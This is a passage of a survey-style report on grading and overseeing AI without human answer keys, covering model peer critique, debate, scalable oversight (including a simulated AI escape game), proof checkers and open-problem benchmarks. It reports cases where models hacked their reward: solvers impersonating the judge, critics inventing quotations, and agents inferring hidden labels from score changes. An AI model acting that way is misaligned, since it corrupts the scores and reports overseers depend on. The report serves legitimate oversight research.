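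If β is 2 points higher than α, the answer to a typical question (δ = 0) has an 88% chance of surviving. If the question is one point harder (δ = 1), the chance falls to 73%. Nobody has to label a question's difficulty in advance, because the fitting procedure estimates it from the results.

The score α combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors, because the results can't separate them. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a mistake. Marro and colleagues therefore warn against treating α as a measure of general ability.

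### Eight models test one another

Marro and colleagues tried the protocol on mathematics with eight models. The weakest was GPT-3.5, and the four strongest, all from late 2025, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas, for a total of 352. With seven other models answering each question, there were 2,464 possible question-and-answer pairs.

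The weaker models were poor at writing questions. Given five attempts per area, GPT-3.5 produced a valid question in only eight of the 44 areas, while the four strongest models succeeded in all 44. The 271 questions that remained produced 1,897 results.

The writers accepted 1,201 of the answers and challenged 618. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of the challenges, and only 44 disputes about answers went to human judges, who had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. The human judges also ruled on 17 complaints about questions or their writers' own answers, and on 125 claims from trial runs and earlier attempts to write questions.

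The human judging took about 90 hours. If that covers all 186 rulings, they averaged about half an hour each. Grading one whole competition proof for *Hard2Verify* took two and a half hours. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that experts can save much of their time by ruling only on alleged errors.

The ranking of models as answerers resembled their rankings on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). The scores also predicted 92% of the results that Marro and colleagues had held back, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they replaced the human judges with any one of the eight models, the ranking of answerers hardly changed (correlations of 0.98 to 1).

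The correlations with the competitions are less impressive than they look, because the eight models fall into two very different groups. The four strongest scored between 82% and 98% on the competitions, and the other four between 1% and 28%. A method that separated these groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the protocol can serve its main purpose, which is to rank the best models.

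The test with weak judges also proves less than it seems to. People had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results (about 2%), so even bad replacements could hardly have changed the ranking. The models usually agreed with the human rulings, which is better evidence but comes from few disputes.

The questions were also not very hard for the best models. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all eight, to estimate how many answers were right. It judged 97% to 99% of the answers from the four strongest models to be correct, compared with 16% of those from GPT-3.5. One question was to find the singular points of a curve, and another was to prove a standard result about surfaces. The models could write valid questions without human help, but they wrote few that models at their own level got wrong, so a developer who needs difficult questions would need more than this.

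### Surviving criticism and being right

An answer can survive because it is right or because the critics missed an error. Every other model checks the original question, but only the model that wrote the question checks an answer to it. An answer to one of GPT-3.5's questions could therefore pass if GPT-3.5 found no error in it.

Marro and colleagues argue that finding errors is easier than avoiding them. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, including 95% of those from GPT-3.5. But the published scores are consistent with a sample containing no answers that both the critic and GPT-5.4 accepted. The percentages therefore probably measure how often a complaint was justified, not how many errors the critics missed.

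They also looked for surviving answers that contradicted each other, since at least one must be wrong. They found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall, but in only three of 1,570 pairs from the four strongest models. The low rate is reassuring if the models tend to make different mistakes, but the check can't detect a mistake they all make.

There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that mistakes overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

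Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much this weakens a panel of judges. They asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries roughly as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges who err independently. In a panel of ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their ρ was 0.56. They counted as only 1.4 judges, and made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

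Adding weaker models makes a panel's errors more independent but does not always improve its decisions. A panel of six leading and five smaller models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A unanimous vote in the protocol of Marro and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than one from the same number of independent judges, and unanimous votes settled most of the disputes. People offer a more independent check, but the human judges could consult language models and may have picked up the same mistakes.

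The method also needs subjects in which most errors have short witnesses, as they often do in mathematics and programming. A short witness is harder to imagine for a mediocre research proposal or poor policy advice, and Marro and colleagues caution against using the protocol for such work. Where the protocol does apply, a developer can later correct some of the earlier results by running stronger critics on the same questions, without writing a new test.

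### Oversight and debate as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how a weaker model's chances of successfully overseeing a stronger one depend on the gap in ability between them. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten times for every loss. The models played four games: judging a debate, finding the killer in the party game Mafia, spotting malicious changes to code, and stopping an AI in a simulated company from escaping.

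| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for a chain in which each model, once checked, helps oversee a slightly stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues found that the chances of success fall further as the overseen models become stronger.

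Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Still, guessing between two answers succeeds half the time, so a 52% success rate would be too low to produce a usable answer key.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with people. The 507 participants each chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

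Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single model that argued for one answer did not help. In another group, where the researchers combined several people's answers and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

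The people made real progress, but they started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, partly because many held mistaken beliefs about the topics. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, and a group that small could also have reached the final score of 57.6% by luck. Debate can correct misconceptions, but labels that are wrong 35% to 42% of the time cannot replace an expert's.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a model judge. One model answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge could see the problem, the answer and the arguments. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the answering model. In the other two, it made no difference.

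The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. One critique was as useful as a longer exchange and takes less computation. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. To find out whether a new pairing met the conditions, a developer would need some problems with trusted answers, so experts would still have to label a sample.

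### Training a model to satisfy its judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do badly once a model trains on its verdicts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) showed this with small models and school mathematics problems, using judges that did not see the answer key. In one run, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%.

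None of the 12 pairings of model and judge raised accuracy by more than four points. The larger of the two models gained about five points when the reward was based on the correct answers, so the judge probably caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with correct answers.

A judge accepted one solution in which a model worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The error was easy to see in the last line, but nobody had pointed the judge to it. Better judges accepted a smaller share of wrong answers. Wang found no clear evidence that the gap between the judge and the model mattered in itself.

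*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) added a critic to this kind of training. Reward hacking means learning to exploit a judge's mistakes, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems and also wrote critiques of the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

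| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. It also kept accuracy near its peak. Without the critic, the solver learned tricks such as adding comments that appeared to come from the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or the critic. Preventing the decline in accuracy is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

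The critic learned to cheat too. Without a length limit, it won almost every dispute by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack nearly all of them because its reward was higher when the solver lost. When they made the judge weaker still, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

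The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better. Debate training is the strongest evidence so far that a weak judge can replace some expert labels during training, but this evidence comes only from mathematics problems with known answers.

### AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods

In the early experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, models trained on a weak supervisor's labels still performed much worse than models trained on correct ones. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had used AI agents to search for ways to close this gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their task was to train a model with 4 billion parameters using only labels from a model with 0.5 billion. Each label marked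 the better of two chatbot answers.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, so the stronger model did almost as well as if it had trained on correct labels. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

One of their methods recovered 93% of the gap. Without using any labels, it searches the stronger model's internal states for a pattern that seems to separate better answers from worse ones. It gives more weight to the weak model's labels that fit this pattern, then adjusts the stronger model to make confident choices that stay the same when the two answers swap places.

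The winning method needs no expert labels to train the stronger model, but the search for that method depended on correct labels, which experts or some other trusted source had to supply. The agents could not see these labels, but a program used them to score each set of predictions the agents submitted. The agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever worked.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on judging mathematics and code. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on code. They also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system. That method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but it raised Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could have been chance.

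The agents also found ways to get high scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

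Anthropic later asked automated researchers to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, such as deception and flattery. Their methods did better than ideas from experienced human researchers, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. As in the earlier project, the agents had tests that could score their attempts. If experts cannot supply trustworthy labels for a task, the agents have no reliable way to score their attempts, and using a poor substitute for those labels is risky because the agents are good at finding loopholes.

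## 2026: targets that need no human answer key

When nobody can supply correct labels, developers now use four kinds of grader to recognise good answers. All four still require some human input.

| Grader | What it confirms | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof is valid | A formal statement that says what they meant |
| Tests run on a program | The program behaves correctly in the cases tried | The cases, and safeguards against shortcuts |
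| Measured outcome | The answer worked, by some chosen measure | The measure, the experiment and the time to wait |
| Recognisable solution to an open problem | The solution has the required properties | A problem worth solving and a way to check it |

Software tests are the most familiar of these targets. People can grade a sorting program without writing one, by checking that its output is in order. But a program that always returned an empty list would pass, so the tests must also check that the output contains every item from the input. Real tests have similar gaps. On four of the Terminal-Bench tasks described earlier, agents could pass only by tricking the grading program.

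### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's first mathematics tests used problems whose authors knew the answers. In early 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems with no known solution. Models had already solved a few open problems elsewhere, but Besiroglu and colleagues noted that it was difficult to tell whether those problems mattered or how hard people had tried to solve them.

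Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of three mathematicians screens them for significance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even the lowest of the four grades requires that a problem be at least 10 years old and that two independent teams have worked on it. The highest grade is for problems whose solutions could rank among the year's best mathematical results in any area.

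Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to search. But a computer only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows to check a proposed answer.

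Other verifiers are much harder to write. According to a notice on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, contributors must supply the verifier with documentation and test cases, an account of the problem's history and significance, and the exact wording to give the models. Their pay depends mostly on how complex the verifier is.

Epoch AI tests the verifiers on similar problems with known solutions, but this does not catch every fault. When it expanded the collection to 50 problems in July 2026, it removed two whose verifiers could not detect correct solutions reliably enough, and another that it no longer considered significant. It later removed a fourth because the required counterexample might be too large for the verifier to check.

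The first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian and Larson had tried to prove it several times since, and Brian planned to publish the solution. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited the result to three people and Claude. Epoch AI credited another solution that month to people, because one of the mathematicians involved said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone.

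Most mathematical questions ask for a proof rather than an object that a program can inspect. Epoch AI uses the proof checker Lean for these. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in its test, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that with larger budgets and repeated attempts, the model solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000, most of it spent on failed attempts.

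Some of that cost comes from formalising the proof for the grader. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model that fails the Erdős test may therefore have found the right idea but reached its budget limit while formalising it.

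UQ (2025) extends the approach to other subjects. It consists of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The questions were screened with simple rules, then by language models, then by human reviewers. A program could not check the answers to many of the questions, so models first look for faults in each proposed answer, and people judge those that pass. In the original tests, the best model's answers passed the models' check on 15% of the questions, and people confirmed that some of these were correct. UQ therefore saves experts from reading most of the wrong answers, but they still decide which answers are right.

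Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its open problems cannot be solved in the form the verifiers require. A problem that every model fails is no use for ranking or training them. In the Erdős results, Astra solved one problem in two of four attempts and two others in one of three, which is the mixture of success and failure that training needs. But each of those solutions cost between $363 and $1,384.

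An open problem also stops being a test once someone publishes the answer, so Epoch AI retires it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved within a few months. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee and the company's internal models proved in November.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

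On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

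OpenAI disclosed more than usual about how it got the results. The mathematician Terence Tao had complained, Adamczewski and Bloom recount, that AI companies announced their successes but not their failures, and often left out the costs and the amount of human guidance. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made some progress on about 9% of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

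Reading the results takes people much longer. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. About 400 have none, including the three that OpenAI withdrew. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain, because nobody could have read the others carefully by then.

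First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gives a rough idea of the labour involved. It posed ten problems, with known solutions of at most 12 pages, to five AI systems. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the results, so they spent 60 working days on at most 50 solutions, or at least 1.2 days on each. At 1.2 days each, the 400 manuscripts would take one person 480 working days, or about two years.

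This estimate could be too high or too low. Checking OpenAI's manuscripts might take less time, because the experts at First Proof also graded writing and citations, and because many of the manuscripts concern the same problem. But it might take longer, because the problems at First Proof already had short human solutions, whereas OpenAI's model was working on open problems. The answers themselves were cheap to produce. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems at First Proof for $36 in total, which would pay for less than half an hour of expert work at Mercor's average rate.

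Formalisation may clear much of the backlog before people do. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

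### What a proof checker confirms

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the theorem people had in mind. Xena illustrates this with a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

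That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the writer corrected the zeros but accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4. Fermat proved that case, so a model could easily prove the statement, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

A Lean expert can usually spot such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are missing from Lean's trusted library. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, all written by AI. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom proved the theorem,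 since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. This kind of evidence isn't available when a model is working on an unproved conjecture.

For their Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 formal statements from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch AI is still looking for more experts to check them.

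People also have to compare the formal statement with the paper it accompanies. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

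In December, OpenAI published six papers and a Lean proof that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to refute the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers exactly one. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but readers must rely on the written arguments for that claim.

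Running the checker can be difficult too. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blogger kept running out of memory when he tried to check it, until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean also had a bug in 2026 that could have let it accept an invalid proof. A model pushed to get a proof accepted might look for such bugs, so Epoch AI uses a version of the checker designed to withstand cheating.

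*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A mistake in an unchecked definition could affect every later project that builds on it.

### Authors who must explain their papers

Even after a proof is verified, people still have to decide whether the result is interesting and what to do with it. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". Conferences now receive many papers whose authors may be unable to help with these decisions.

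The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or the field. The committee feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions.

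Under the new rules, nobody may author more than five submissions. Authors must be human, and their names and papers are public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas, the difficulties and why the result matters. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk.

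The video tests whether the authors understand their paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbid using it to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers need not watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. So the conference could reject a correct theorem because none of its authors can explain it. This makes sense for a meeting where researchers come to learn from each other, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the theorem is true.

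The rules have not prevented a surge. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. With three reviews per paper and no outside help, each of the committee's 99 members would have to write about 50 reviews. Watching every video would take about 700 hours. The *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asks researchers how FOCS, another theory conference, should change its reviewing. It runs until January 2027.

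### Measuring results in the world

A scientific experiment can give an answer that no expert knew in advance. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build tests around such answers. A team at the company Apodex surveyed 561 industries, collected 423 valuable problems and chose 20 for the first release. Some have outcomes that are already known but hidden from the model, while others will be scored later using new evidence.

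One problem concerns adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. A model has to predict whether altered versions of the virus's protein shell will work, which tissues they will enter and what shape they will take. It also has to design new versions with limited experimental feedback. Laboratory measurements show how well each version performs, so nobody needs to know the best design to grade these tasks.

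The measurements may still miss the real goal. A therapy should help patients, but finding out whether it does can take years, so the test may instead measure how the virus performs in the laboratory. A model could do better on that measure without producing a better treatment. Experts have to choose the measure and judge how far to trust it.

Models can also get a good score without solving the problem. If the outcome is already known, a model may have read about it in training or find it online. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the results outside the model's environment and disqualify attempts that show signs of leaked data. Waiting for future evidence avoids most of this risk but delays the score.

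When the outcome is slow to arrive, Apodex also scores how the model worked. Its six criteria include whether the model used its tools correctly, considered alternatives, supported its claims with evidence and fixed its errors. The judge does not see the final result or the model's private reasoning. These scores are available immediately, but a model trained on them might learn only to make its work look careful.

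Apodex reports that its system beat the best published results on all four virus tasks by 7%. On problems about finding new uses for existing drugs, specialised tools and data raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 7.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the older GPT-5.5. The company built both the tests and the system, so outside groups need to repeat the virus result. The tests do show that researchers can grade answers against experimental data without a human-written key, at least when somebody has already paid for the experiments.

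### Beyond mathematics and code

The approach should extend most easily to engineering and laboratory science, where people can often measure a design's performance soon after building or simulating it. For example, engineers can measure a chip design's speed and power consumption even if none of them could have produced it. Experts would then spend less time writing questions and answers and more time deciding what to measure.

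Professional advice is harder to grade by its results. In the tax assignment described earlier, GPT-6 Astra failed to warn Anna that she would lose her exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027. If the sale closed on time, she would pay what she expected and the result would not reveal the omission, though an expert reading the answer could notice it at once.

Averaging over many clients would help, but if better advice raised the share of good outcomes from 50% to 60%, a standard statistical test would need nearly 400 cases with each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A court case or a tax audit may take years to finish, and the developer would have replaced the model long before the results came in.

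Research proposals pose a further difficulty because funders learn how the projects they paid for turned out, but not whether the rejected ones would have done better. Developers could fund some projects at random to get a fairer comparison, but each comparison would cost as much as the research itself.

Outcomes are also a poor guide when checking is meant to prevent harm. In the example from Burns and colleagues, running the model's million lines of code might reveal a danger, but only after the code had done the damage. Developers need to judge this kind of work before anyone acts on it. A proof checker can help if people can state exactly what "safe" means. Otherwise, the decision still depends on human or AI judges.
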